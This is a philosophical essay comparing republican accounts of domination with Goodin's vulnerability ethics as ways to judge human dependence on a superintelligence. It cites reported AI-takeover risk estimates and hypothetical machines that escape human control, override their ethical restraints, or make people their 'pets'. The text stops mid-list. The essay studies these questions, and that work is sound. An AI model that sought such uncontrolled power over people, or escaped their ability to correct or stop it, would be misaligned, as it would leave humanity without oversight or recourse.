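# Vulnerability ethics and republican domination as accounts of human dependence on a superintelligence

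## The question of living at a superintelligence's mercy

Republicanism and vulnerability ethics both address what a weaker party can complain of when its life depends on a stronger one. Republicans, in the philosophical sense unrelated to any political party, understand freedom as the absence of domination, so a person is free as long as no one else holds unchecked power over her choices. Writers on vulnerability start from the fact that people can be harmed and need one another, and they derive duties of protection and care from it. Philosophers developed both accounts for relations among human beings. A machine far more capable than any human being would be a new kind of stronger party, and people were worrying about such a machine more than half a century ago.

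In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted the computer scientist Marvin Minsky on what might happen if people let computers run a country's economy and defences. Minsky thought that once the machines had control, people might never get it back and would survive at the machines' sufferance. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." His timetable was badly wrong. He expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, and colleagues whom Darrach consulted thought it would take fifteen. His argument that people could not just pull the plug has held up better. He thought that by then, switching the system off would be like cutting off the country's food supply.

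Suppose superintelligent machines looked after every human being as good owners look after a pet, providing a long life, good health, plenty to do and hardly any orders. One view is that the only thing wrong with this arrangement would be the chance that the good treatment might end. The problem would then be reliability, and engineers could solve it by making the machines dependably kind. Anyone who suspects that something would still be wrong has to say what it is, and vulnerability ethics and the republican account of domination offer different answers.

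The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition covers only ability, not kindness or power. A superintelligence that answers questions in a sealed room, and that people can turn off, has nobody at its mercy, though whether anybody could keep it there is disputed. The worry here is about a superintelligence that people have come to depend on completely and can no longer stop.

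Some researchers now think people could soon be living at a superintelligence's mercy. On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped devise the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He also objected that a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination", which would be true even if nobody died. A week later he put the risk over the following year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk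 next year at about 10%*). His objection about sovereignty is worth examining even for readers who doubt these estimates.

### Harm, wrong and bad luck

People living at a superintelligence's mercy might have any of three complaints, which are easy to confuse. They might say that the machine harms them or may well do so, that it wrongs them even though it leaves them no worse off, or that their situation is bad and they have nobody to accuse.

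Harm is the most familiar of these. To harm people is to set back their interests, for example by killing them, making them ill or wrecking their plans. But harming someone is not the same as wronging them. If a baker opens a better shop across the road from an old one and ruins it, he harms its owner without wronging her.

The claim that someone can be wronged without being harmed needs more argument. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, discusses an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, a stranger enters your home without damaging the locks, using keys, and naps in your bed. He wears a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas and leaves everything clean. He has plainly wronged you, even though you have lost nothing.

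That is awkward for anyone who thinks that an act wrongs a person only by going against her interests. The philosopher David Owens proposes that people also have an interest in being able to decide whether such an act counts as a wrong. Healey objects that this assumes what it should explain. He sketches an alternative, following T. M. Scanlon and Rahul Kumar, in which interests help determine which rules people can reasonably reject. Because people care about privacy and about running their own lives, they can reasonably reject any rule that would let strangers use their beds. They are therefore entitled to expect strangers to stay out, and a stranger who comes in wrongs them by violating that expectation, whether or not it harms them.

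An argument along these lines might show how a machine that only ever did people good could still wrong them. But it would have to go further than the nap example, because the napper did act, by coming in. A kind master on a quiet afternoon does nothing to his slaves, and if he wrongs them then, he does so by holding a power over them that no one should hold. It is an open question whether holding power without using it can wrong anybody.

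Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, distinguishes a bad situation with nobody to accuse from a wrong by asking which feelings fit it. Resentment and indignation make sense when something wrongful has happened, but it is a kind of error to be angry at a stone after stubbing a toe on it, or to resent a hurricane. Estlund is mainly interested in a harder sort of case, where a social arrangement leaves someone badly off although everyone visibly involved has behaved decently. In an example he takes from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, a single parent named Sandy is about to lose her home because the owner is selling the building for condominiums, and she can afford almost nothing else. Estlund sets out the difficulties both with saying that Sandy has suffered a wrong without a culprit and with saying that her situation is only very bad, and he does not decide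 between them. The same doubt would arise about a machine that ruined people's lives without taking them into account.

The line between misfortune and injustice also moves. Yack (1991), in *Injustice and the Victim's Voice*, a review of Judith Shklar's book *The Faces of Injustice*, explains why Shklar distrusted that line. An earthquake is a misfortune, but its victims also suffer an injustice if less complacent officials could have prevented much of the damage. Shklar calls this passive injustice, the failure to prevent a wrong when one has the power and the occasion. What people regard as unavoidable depends partly on the technology of the day and partly on who is describing the event, and victims and officials tend to describe it differently. Unlike an earthquake, a superintelligence would have been built by someone, so people who found no fault with the machine might still blame its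 makers.

### Owing something to someone

*Directed Duties and Moral Repair* (Jonker, 2020) starts with the example of a man who has promised to help Stephanie move house. If he stays in bed, he does wrong, and he also wrongs Stephanie, because he owed it to her to turn up. Philosophers call a duty owed to someone a directed duty. It connects the person who owes, the person who is owed and the act, and it requires neither a promise nor an acquaintance. An arsonist, for example, wrongs the owner of the house even if the two have never met.

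Some duties are owed to no one in particular. Scanlon's example is the duty not to cut down a redwood just for fun, which excludes competing reasons in the same way that a promise does. Duties owed to a particular person therefore cannot be distinguished by how firmly they bind. Some philosophers say the difference is that the person owed the duty has a special standing to demand it, which others lack. Jonker thinks this is either too obscure to help or false to ordinary practice, because bystanders may properly insist on the duty too, and it is good that they do when the victim is too timid to stand up for herself or unaware of what is happening. In his view, the victim's special role comes after the wrong, when she is the proper person to receive an apology and redress, and can accept the apology and forgive.

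This gives us a rough test for harder cases, which is to ask who would owe an apology, to whom, and for what. The napper owes the householder an apology, but nobody owes one for the hurricane. Most readers will think that a master who never struck his slaves would still owe them an apology for having been their master.

The test assumes that whoever holds power can have duties, which may not be true of a machine. Jonker begins from the ordinary understanding that a duty should have a distinctive place in one's deliberation and that anyone who ignores it is open to blame. A superintelligence might be able to have duties in this sense, or it might only behave as if it could. If it could owe nothing to anyone, it could not wrong the people under it. They would have to take their complaint to other human beings or accept that no one was answerable for it.

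### The slave and the infant

Republicans object to total dependence because it involves domination, which means being subject to another agent's power to interfere in one's choices at will, whether or not the agent uses that power. They call such power arbitrary only in the sense that the people under it do not control or check it, so a gentle ruler's power can be as arbitrary as a cruel one's. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, identifies freedom with not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

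The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard human example of a group of slaves whose master is generally well-meaning. The law lets him whip them whenever he likes, but he mostly leaves them alone. A slave who learns to read the master's moods will suffer less interference over the years, but republicans deny that he is becoming any freer. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) applies this reasoning to machines, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate its citizens if they had no effective way to contest its actions.

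Vulnerability ethics considers dependence from the weaker party's side. O'Neill (1998), in *Vulnerability and finitude*, observed that power has always been central to political thought, while its counterpart, vulnerability, has been discussed much less. To be vulnerable is to be susceptible to harm to one's body, interests or projects. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI systems that present themselves in human ways, treats this as part of being human and traces duties to the fact that some parties can be harmed by others "and know it". The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues more specifically that the duty falls specially on those whose choices a person's interests are specially vulnerable to.

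A human example of living at another's mercy is an infant with a parent. The infant cannot feed itself, leave or object in words, and the parent could easily injure or neglect it. Because the parent is so much stronger, she owes the infant food, warmth and protection. She wrongs it if she fails to provide them, but not merely by being stronger.

Each example is a problem for the other account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination*, Pettit has accepted that caring and uncaring mothers alike would dominate their children in a state of nature. Some feminist critics think this makes all care look suspect, since anyone who cleans a wound could infect it instead. Republicans can reply that even a very valuable relationship may be better with less arbitrary power in it. Laws on children's rights improved family life in this way. The slave is the harder example for vulnerability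 ethics, because care theorists need to explain what a master still owes his slaves if he feeds them, nurses them and never strikes them.

Neither example fits a superintelligence exactly, because infants grow up, and slaves can go free and were always their masters' equals in ability. Rost supposes a gap in capability that is permanent and so wide that citizens may be unable to tell when an interference counts as arbitrary. He concludes that the problem of domination then calls for new moral theory, since better institutions would not solve it. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

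### Four cases

The accounts are easier to compare on fixed cases than on superintelligence in general. In what follows a keeper is a superintelligence on whose will or conduct human life wholly depends, and there are four versions of it:

- The kind keeper treats people well but could stop.
- The fixed keeper treats people well and is built so that it never wants to harm them.
- The indifferent power pursues a project of its own and affects people only as a side effect.
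- The withdrawing provider supplies what people live on and may cease to.

The kind keeper is Minsky's lucky outcome, and the closest of the four to the indulgent master. Daily life could be exactly the same under the fixed keeper, but its good conduct does not depend on a choice that might go the other way. People have no more control over it than over the kind keeper. Anyone who thinks the risk is the only problem with being a pet should find the fixed keeper unobjectionable.

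An indifferent power does not attend to people. Darrach's article already raised the idea that a computer in charge of vital decisions might override its ethical instructions without malice, merely through "computer creativity overcoming external restraints". Such a system might flood a valley because it needed a reservoir. The people in the valley would lose their homes to something that had no intentions toward them, which would put them somewhere between the victims of a tyrant and the victims of a hurricane.

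A provider can harm the people who depend on it without using force, by withdrawing its support. Minsky's remark about the food supply concerned humans switching off a machine, but here the machine stops providing for humans. People who live on support that they cannot replace and have nothing to offer in return are in a similar position. The computer scientist David Duvenaud argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them. If machines did the work and a state payment became people's only income, he expected many citizens to become more or less full-time activists, because pressing the government would be their only way to get ahead.

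## How the domination account finds a wrong in kind treatment

The kind keeper harms nobody, so anyone who objects to living under it needs a complaint that does not rest on harm. Republicans have one, since the kind master is a standard example in their tradition. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) makes this complaint against superintelligent machines, starting from the definition of domination in Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

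### The capacity to interfere in a choice

Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a draft for a seminar at New York University, lists four ways to interfere in a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* gives the example of a bicycle. If A runs over B's bicycle, B can no longer ride it. If A slashes a tyre, B can ride only after a repair, which is a different option. If A persuades a credulous B that only idiots cycle, A has interfered even though the bicycle is intact. A superintelligence would presumably be very persuasive, so it might interfere a great deal without using force.

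Pettit also counts some refusals to help as interference. O'Shea's *Civic Republican Disability Justice* cites Pettit's example of a pharmacist who refuses to sell a medicine in an emergency, or who exploits the customer's need by raising the price enormously.

An agent dominates people simply by being able to do such things to them. In the 2026 draft, an employer can fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. She can speak only because the employer is willing, so Pettit thinks she has latitude but lacks liberty. The kind keeper's subjects would always be in her position.

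The definition also includes the phrase "certain choices" because some choices matter much more than others. Having no say over where to live, for example, is far worse than having no say over where to sit in a café. Pettit now holds that domination becomes clearly objectionable when it affects a person's basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as managing one's own affairs, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. Everybody must also be able to exercise these liberties at the same time, so a liberty to attack one's neighbours does not count. A keeper on which all human life depended could interfere in every basic liberty.

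### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled"

The word "arbitrary" has caused the most trouble. In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary if it was subject only to the decision of the agent, who could choose it or not at pleasure. He added that nothing then forces the agent to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. The kind keeper's power is arbitrary in this sense, though a defender might argue that a machine which always served people's interests would not have arbitrary power. The keeper serves those interests only because it is kind, and nothing forces it to. It would also go by its own understanding of their interests, which might differ from theirs.

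Pettit later preferred the word "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary". People naturally contrast arbitrary power with power used for good reasons, and on that reading a wise and kind master's power would not be arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, he changed the word for clarity and did not change his view. In the 2026 draft he distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, which is one that nobody checks, from a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a power to interfere for bad reasons.

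In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only with twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses to return them that evening, he interferes in her choice but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions and is accountable to her. If a kind keeper locked the same cupboard because it judged that she drank too much, it would dominate her, even though she would be just as sober.

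Republicans disagree about who must control power to prevent domination. The political theorist Frank Lovett argued in his earlier work that power stops being arbitrary once publicly known rules reliably constrain it, whoever writes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted the uncomfortable consequence that racial segregation in the American South and apartheid in South Africa might have ceased to be systems of domination, though they would have remained oppressive, if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules. Pettit thinks that the people subject to a power must share in controlling it. This disagreement would matter a great deal if a superintelligence were reliably held to a published code in which no human had a say.

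People can share control of a power without approving each use of it. Pettit suggested in 1997 that a decision need not be arbitrary if the people it affects can contest it more or less effectively when it goes against their interests or ideas. For this, officials must give reasons that others can debate in public, everyone must have an equal opportunity to object, and impartial bodies must hear the objections. In the 2026 draft he offers a "tough-luck test" for whether such a system is good enough. Someone who learns that the state will build a prison in her backyard should have good reason to think that she was just unlucky, and that the decision would have been the same without any ill will toward her.

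Rost explains why a kind keeper could not avoid dominating people just by inviting objections and answering each one patiently and at length. Independent central banks avoid dominating the public, so far as they do, because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. A formal right to override a superintelligence would be worth little if people could not exercise it in practice.

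### Looking others in the eye

No law could protect people from every possible interference, so Pettit needs a standard for when protection is enough, which he calls the eyeball test. People pass if they can look one another in the eye and nobody's ability to interfere with them gives them good reason to be afraid or to defer. Pettit allows that social norms, or just the prospect of ostracism, may be enough to keep the rich from using certain powers against others.

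The test is whether people have reason to be afraid, and their feelings may not reflect this. Pettit points out that a free person may be fearful out of timidity and an unfree one defiant out of courage. Sparrow describes the test slightly differently, as showing whether people feel dominated and, assuming they generally understand their relationships, whether they are. That version would work badly for the kind keeper, whose subjects might come to feel completely at ease. On Pettit's version, their ease would be irrelevant because the keeper's power would still give them good reason to defer.

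Sparrow expects that most people would not feel at ease anyway. Looking into the machine's cameras would not reassure them that they were its equals. They would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs and cats please the people who feed them. They would also find it harder to make plans while wondering how it might respond. He thinks many women and employees already know what it is like to be subject to someone who can upset their lives on a whim.

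O'Shea thinks the eyeball test is an unfortunate image, since some disabled people cannot see or "walk tall", and that it leaves unclear how much protection equal status requires. That vagueness hardly matters here, because people under a keeper would be nowhere near the threshold. It matters more that, as O'Shea also notes, Pettit wrote his account of social justice for adults who are "able-minded" enough to play an informed part in shaping what the state does. If nobody could follow the keeper's decisions, every human adult might fall short of that standard.

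### Wills, possibilities and knowledge

In his 2026 draft, Pettit replies to Niko Kolodny, who thinks the real complaint in cases like slavery is about ranking as someone's inferior. Pettit also refines his own account in three ways, all of which help identify what is wrong with the kind keeper.

Pettit distinguishes depending on another's will from depending on circumstances. He calls freedom from the first kind of dependence "independency" rather than "independence", because "independence" suggests that a free person is self-sufficient. Nobody dominates a village that relies entirely on rain. If a landowner buys the only well and can close it whenever she likes, the villagers need water as much as before, but now they have a master. So republicans do not object to dependence on a superintelligence merely because it is total. Circumstances still matter indirectly, since needy people are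 easier to dominate. Pettit mentions workers whose skills a new technology has made redundant, and who might then accept contracts that put them under someone's power.

Kolodny also accuses republicans of worrying about mere possibilities. Pettit replies by distinguishing an agent's ability to interfere with you from the possibility that some agent will gain that ability. Someone who walks into a café full of hostile racists is already under their power if each customer knows that the others would back him in throwing the visitor out. Any set of strangers might conceivably band together against someone, but until they are in a position to do so, this is only a risk, which should worry people in proportion to its probability. Being under an agent's power gives people a further complaint, which does not shrink as interference becomes less likely.

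Making machines dependably kind would reduce the risk of bad treatment, perhaps to almost nothing, but people would be just as much under the machines' power as before, so the complaint of domination would remain. On Pettit's distinction, people have only a risk to worry about as long as no superintelligence can override them. They would have a master as soon as one could, even if it never did.

To dominate people, a superintelligence would also have to know that it could interfere with them. Pettit holds that an agent unaware of its means of interfering does not yet have a power of interference. The people under a power need not know about it. Someone who learns years later that another person could have interfered in her basic liberties will realise that she was less free than she thought. Kolodny objects that a hidden power is likely to come to light. Pettit agrees, but he takes this to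 show only that domination is likely to begin. A superintelligence unaware of its power would presumably discover it soon. Whether a machine can know things in the relevant sense, or be the kind of agent that dominates, is a separate question.

Pettit thinks that a complaint about domination must be addressed to someone who could put things right, but this may be a bystander, such as the state, and there may be nobody to blame. He warns against turning complaints into indictments. A kind superintelligence that had never sought its power might therefore owe nobody an apology, though its subjects would still have a grievance. Pettit's theory may not need a word as strong as "wrong" to describe that grievance.

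### Dependence and the cost of leaving

Pettit defines domination by one party's power over another. Lovett's 2010 book, *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, adds dependence to the definition, so that someone under another party's arbitrary power suffers more domination the more she depends on her relationship with that party. O'Shea takes dependence to rise with how much someone would lose by leaving, and with the risk and difficulty of leaving. An employee who could start an equally good job tomorrow has little to fear from a tyrannical boss. Someone with mobility problems in a remote area may lose a way to see her friends if she falls out with the volunteers who take her. Someone too ill to work, and unsure of getting state benefits, runs a risk by leaving the partner who helps to pay the bills.

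If all human life depended on a keeper, nobody could leave it. On Lovett's definition, its domination of people would therefore be close to the greatest possible, however well it treated them. Treating them well could even increase the domination, because the more the keeper did for people, the less able they would be to manage without it.

Lovett also describes dominating power more broadly than Pettit does, as the power to make someone's choices better or worse for them. O'Shea imagines a specialist healthcare team that gives a chronically ill patient extra treatment and can withdraw it if he seems uncooperative or misses an occasional appointment. The patient has reason to obey even if the team never withdraws anything. Withholding a benefit plainly falls under Lovett's description, though it is debatable whether it counts as interference in Pettit's sense.

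In 2022 Lovett dropped his requirement that one party be more powerful than the other, in light of Andreas Schmidt's example of two equally fast gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other. The revision doesn't affect the case of the keeper, since nobody could match the keeper's power.

On either theorist's account, domination lessens only if the master has less unchecked power or his subjects depend on him less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this approach with the old advice books that tried to make princes better people. Making a superintelligence kinder is like trying to improve the prince, so on either account it would not by itself lessen domination.

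### Sparrow's argument

Most people who worry about superintelligence, according to Sparrow, concentrate on the "Friendly AI problem", which is how to make sure that such a machine stays well disposed toward human beings. He argues that solving it would still leave them unfree. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets the argument out as a series of premises, which in slightly condensed form run as follows:

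1. People should want to be free.
2. If people should want to be free, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
5. Therefore people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow takes this as a strong reason to halt research that might produce one. He concentrates on the fourth premise, because a friendly machine might seem able to hold enormous power without holding it arbitrarily.

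A superintelligence might interfere with people only when this was in their interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He thinks that power used in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

A more respectful machine might ask people what they wanted, listen to their deliberations and then carry out their wishes, as an executive serves a legislature. Sparrow concedes that this has some merit, but he thinks a government leaves its citizens free only if it is "hostage to reason". It must justify itself in terms they accept, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could listen to people, but on the usual assumptions about its powers, nobody could overthrow it, so it would consult them only for as long as it chose to.

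The hardest case for Sparrow is a machine that is certain never to want to harm anyone, which he admits pushes republican intuitions about freedom to their limits. He distinguishes a machine that never will want to harm people from one that cannot want to. The first could still harm them if it wanted to, and he thinks this is enough for domination. To leave people free, a machine would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design ruled out the desire. He is unsure whether something with such limits would be a genuine agent, and he doubts that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. He also worries that a machine with permanently fixed motives might have a fixed idea of people's interests that differed from their own.

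Whether anyone could build such a machine is a separate question from whether it would dominate people. Pettit's own theory leaves some room to say that it would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 2012 that a restraint inside an agent could reduce domination only if it disabled the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might, and that otherwise the check had to come from outside. A built-in inability to want to harm people looks rather like a disabling restraint. Sparrow's worry about fixed motives is harder to answer, because a machine that could never act against what it took to be people's interests could still overrule people about what those interests were.

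### Luck's comparison with God

Luck argues that if God takes the machine's place in Sparrow's premises, they imply that people should not want God to exist. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's description of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a God is also perfectly good, because he knows what is best and nothing irrational keeps him from doing it. He might never intervene in the world, since Luck's argument requires only that he could. Many people would like such a God to exist, including some who do not believe in one. They have to find a relevant difference between God and the machine or give up one of the premises.

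Luck finds no difference between God and a superintelligence in any of Sparrow's replies. If benevolence does not stop a machine from dominating people, it does not stop God either. God might consult people before acting, but they could no more depose him than they could a superintelligence, and they could not look him in the eye as an equal. Sparrow questions whether a machine with fixed good motives would be an agent, but a perfectly good God cannot want to do wrong either, and people do not usually conclude from this that he is not an agent. Luck adds that he hopes his readers are incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and they are still agents.

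This comparison may help Luck less than he supposes. If God cannot want to do wrong, God comes close to meeting Sparrow's own condition for leaving people free, whereas a machine that merely happened to have good motives would not. A republican could use this difference to welcome God and refuse the machine, but he would have to give up Pettit's emphasis on control, since people would have no control over a God who was good by nature, and such a God might think it right to act against their wishes. A better argument might be that nobody has to decide whether to make God, while anyone who built a superintelligence would be imposing a master on everyone else, which is more objectionable than being glad that one exists.

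Luck finds no way to show that God would not dominate people, so he asks whether such domination would be so bad. He imagines humanity growing decadent with the help of a friendly superintelligence, and deciding to protect its luxuries by attacking any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. In one version the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the other it can, and it stops the attack. The second machine dominates people, but Luck thinks it is the better one to have. He concludes that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them "for the right reasons". Under what he calls optimal freedom, a master of the right kind would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to step in when that was right.

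He finds support for it in ordinary family life. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive the children of good care and intimacy, which matter more. Even so, she wants parents to adopt the least dominating arrangement they can.

The story about the aliens gives at most a reason to want a machine that can prevent atrocities such as exterminating other civilisations, and Luck's machine has far wider power than that. On Pettit's 2026 account, a basic liberty is one that everybody can exercise together, so exterminating other civilisations would not be a basic liberty, at least if aliens count. A power that could only prevent such atrocities would therefore take away nothing that republicans want to protect. Childhood is a better example, because parents have wide powers and children seem to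 need them to have those powers. But children lack the judgement of adults, and Luck expressly declines to argue that human beings are too immature to govern themselves.

Luck's reply still seriously challenges the first premise, that people should want to be free. Hardly anyone would deny that people should want freedom as one good among others, but Sparrow's conclusion requires that freedom outweigh whatever a friendly superintelligence could provide, and not all republicans give it that much weight. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become a machine's pets. Luck's reply does not weaken the fourth premise, that even a friendly superintelligence would have arbitrary power over people, and his case against God depends on the same reasoning. Luck admits that he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the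 right kind of master. If it turned out to be the wrong kind, the people who had welcomed it could not dismiss it.

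## How another's vulnerability creates a duty

Republicans object to what a stronger party could do to a weaker one. Robert Goodin focuses more on what the stronger party owes. Most people put family, friends and colleagues first and give strangers what is left over. Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that duties to strangers have the same basis as duties to friends and relations, and that people therefore owe strangers much more than they suppose.

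He starts with duties that nearly everyone accepts, works out what explains them, and then looks for the same feature in cases where people had not noticed a duty. If the argument works, a superintelligence that had never promised anything could owe people a great deal, provided it can have duties at all.

### Duties that nobody agreed to

A special duty is one that a person owes to particular others because of some relation to them. Goodin opposes voluntarism, the view that people have special duties only because they have taken them on. Promises are the best example for voluntarism. If Ann promises to drive Ben to hospital, she seems bound because she chose to bind herself.

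Goodin explains promises differently. As Kittay (2016) describes his view in *Two Dogmas of Moral Theory?*, someone who receives a promise makes plans relying on it, and so becomes vulnerable to the person who made it. If Ann promises Ben a lift to his appointment, he does not book a taxi, and he will miss the appointment if she stays at home. Goodin's account helps explain why breaking some promises is much worse than breaking others. It explains less well why Ann would still owe Ben something if he had never trusted her and had booked a taxi anyway. His case therefore depends more on duties where consent is missing or explains little of the duty.

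Parents do not pick a particular child the way people pick friends, and the child may have needs they never imagined, but they still have to meet those needs. According to *Parental Responsibility*, an essay on Goodin from the blog Ethics of Global Responsibility, Goodin accepts that each society decides who will look after an infant, usually the biological parents. But whoever it chooses has the duty because the infant is helpless. Kittay reports that Goodin applies this even to a woman who had motherhood thrust upon her. She is still responsible for the child, although she may meet that responsibility by giving the child up for adoption.

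Voluntarism seems to fit the professions more easily, because doctors and lawyers do agree to take on their clients. *Professional Responsibilities*, from the same series, lists three things that a contract does not explain. Doctor and patient have very little room to negotiate terms. A doctor may normally choose her patients, but she must respond in an emergency. She also has to give notice before she stops treating a patient, and allow him time to find another doctor. Goodin thinks these rules exist because the patient needs something basic, lacks the doctor's knowledge, and would find it harder to replace the doctor than the doctor would to replace the patient. A voluntarist could answer that anyone who becomes a doctor accepts the rules of the profession. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a society should insist on those rules, and any good explanation will mention how much patients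 have at stake.

A stranger's vulnerability can create a duty even without an agreement. *The Stranger Ethic* cites the example of a badly injured man who tells the only person nearby to call an ambulance. She has to call one whether or not she has agreed to help. The essay also reports Goodin's explanation that many ancient societies took hospitality so seriously because travel was dangerous and there were no motels, so travellers depended on whoever lived along the road. Now that travellers can pay for a room, people no longer feel much of a duty to take them in unless they are stranded or refugees.

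Animals are another difficulty for voluntarism. A dog cannot make an agreement, but most people think its owner owes it food and shelter. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* uses the welfare of animals to show that voluntarism covers too few duties. It also doubts that vulnerability explains all the remaining duties, and suggests that special duties may have several sources, including consent. In *Defending the Welfare State*, Obler and Goodin (1986) disagreed about extending the vulnerability account to strangers. Jeffrey Obler disputed that people's responsibility for needy strangers has the same source as their responsibility for their families.

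These examples give good reason to think that people can have special duties without consenting to them. Goodin probably claims too much when he says that vulnerability is the only source of such duties, since the examples do not show this. But they are enough to answer one possible defence of a superintelligence, which is that it never agreed to look after anybody.

### Vulnerable to whom, and for what

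Under Goodin's vulnerability principle, agents are responsible for protecting anyone who is "specially vulnerable" to their choices and actions, or who depends on them. The more vulnerable the person is, the greater the responsibility. *The Vulnerability Principle* explains that he treats vulnerability as a relation, so a claim that someone is vulnerable is incomplete until it specifies which agent could harm or protect her and which of her interests is at risk. For example, a patient may be vulnerable to her surgeon for her life and to her bank for her savings, and each has a special duty to protect only the interest it could harm.

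In the same essay, "specially vulnerable" means under actual threat. A child floundering in a lake is specially vulnerable, but a child walking on the shore is not, even though he would also drown if he fell in. This reading fits rescues well but fits Goodin's own favourite example badly. A healthy baby asleep in a good home is under no threat, yet its parents still have special duties to it because its safety depends on what they choose to do. The difference matters for the kind keeper, because nobody under it would be in danger on an ordinary day, but everybody would depend on its choices as the baby depends on its parents.

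Goodin holds that vulnerability implies an agent with some effective choice over whether to cause or prevent the harm. This may explain a remark that Formosa quotes in *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics*, that it would be odd to call a condemned man "(merely) vulnerable to the hangman". "Vulnerable" suggests that the harm might not happen, but the hangman is going to hang him. Formosa replies that the man is still vulnerable to the hangman, even if not merely vulnerable. That must be right if the principle is to be of any use, because otherwise an agent could escape its duty to protect people by firmly deciding to kill them.

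A harm may be certain because someone has decided on it, or because nobody can now prevent it. A hangman who intends to pull the lever could still refuse, so the prisoner's life depends partly on him. It depends more on a governor who could grant a reprieve, because the prison could replace the hangman. Once the trapdoor has opened, no one can save the prisoner, and Goodin's principle gives grounds only for condemning what people did earlier. Likewise, people whom a superintelligence was certain to kill would be vulnerable to it as long as it could do otherwise. If it could not, anyone applying the principle would have to ask who could still stop it, or who could have stopped it earlier.

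### Who has to act

Ferguson (2013) states the principle more exactly in *The Paradox of Exploitation*. If A's interests are vulnerable to B's actions and choices, B has a special responsibility to protect them. The strength of that responsibility "depends strictly upon the degree to which B can affect A's interests".

Suppose a passenger on a plane stops breathing and has a 10% chance of surviving without help. A cardiologist on board could raise that chance to 70%, a flight attendant trained in resuscitation to 40%, and a philosopher who has only seen it done on television to 12%. The cardiologist can therefore add 60 percentage points, the attendant 30 and the philosopher 2. If the strength of a duty is proportional to the difference its bearer can make, the cardiologist's duty is twice as strong as the attendant's and thirty times as strong as the philosopher's, even though the attendant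 is at work and the cardiologist is on holiday.

How much each person can help also depends on what the others do. Once the cardiologist is treating the passenger, the attendant may add only a few points by fetching equipment, and the philosopher should stay out of the aisle. If the cardiologist refuses to get up, the attendant can again make a difference of 30 points, and she has to act. Goodin places responsibility on whoever has the "last clear chance" to prevent the harm, whatever happened earlier, so the cardiologist's disgraceful refusal does not excuse the attendant.

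Ferguson adds that Goodin sees no important moral difference between acts and omissions, so someone who lets a dependant starve is as much at fault as someone who poisons him. Goodin also gives priority to needs, or vital interests, which people must satisfy before they can do anything else they care about. He describes the theory as consequentialist in form, because people are always responsible for the consequences of what they do and choose.

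Since the duty grows with the power, a superintelligence on which all human life depended would have stronger duties than any human being has ever had. It would have to protect every interest of every living person that it could affect. Republicans object to a machine having this much power, whereas Goodin's principle concerns how much the machine must do with it.

Some philosophers think the principle asks too much even of human beings. Goodin replies that people nearby in space and time are usually more vulnerable to us than people far away, so nobody has to give everything to the distant poor. In Ferguson's account, Ruth Sample objects that modern communications have removed most of this limit, since people can now find out who is starving and send help. Distance would hardly limit a superintelligence's duties either. But the objection that the principle asks too much may be weaker for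 a superintelligence than for a human. Asking a doctor to spend her whole life on strangers seems unreasonable because she has her own life to lead, and a machine may have nothing comparable to give up.

### Dependence that invites exploitation

Nothing so far condemns anyone for being powerful. Goodin also thinks, however, that some kinds of dependence are objectionable even when the stronger party behaves well, and on this point he comes close to the republicans. In the later part of his book he describes when dependence leaves the weaker party open to exploitation. Going by the summaries in Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, and Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2014), in *Vulnerability*, his conditions are these:

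- The two parties have unequal power over each other.
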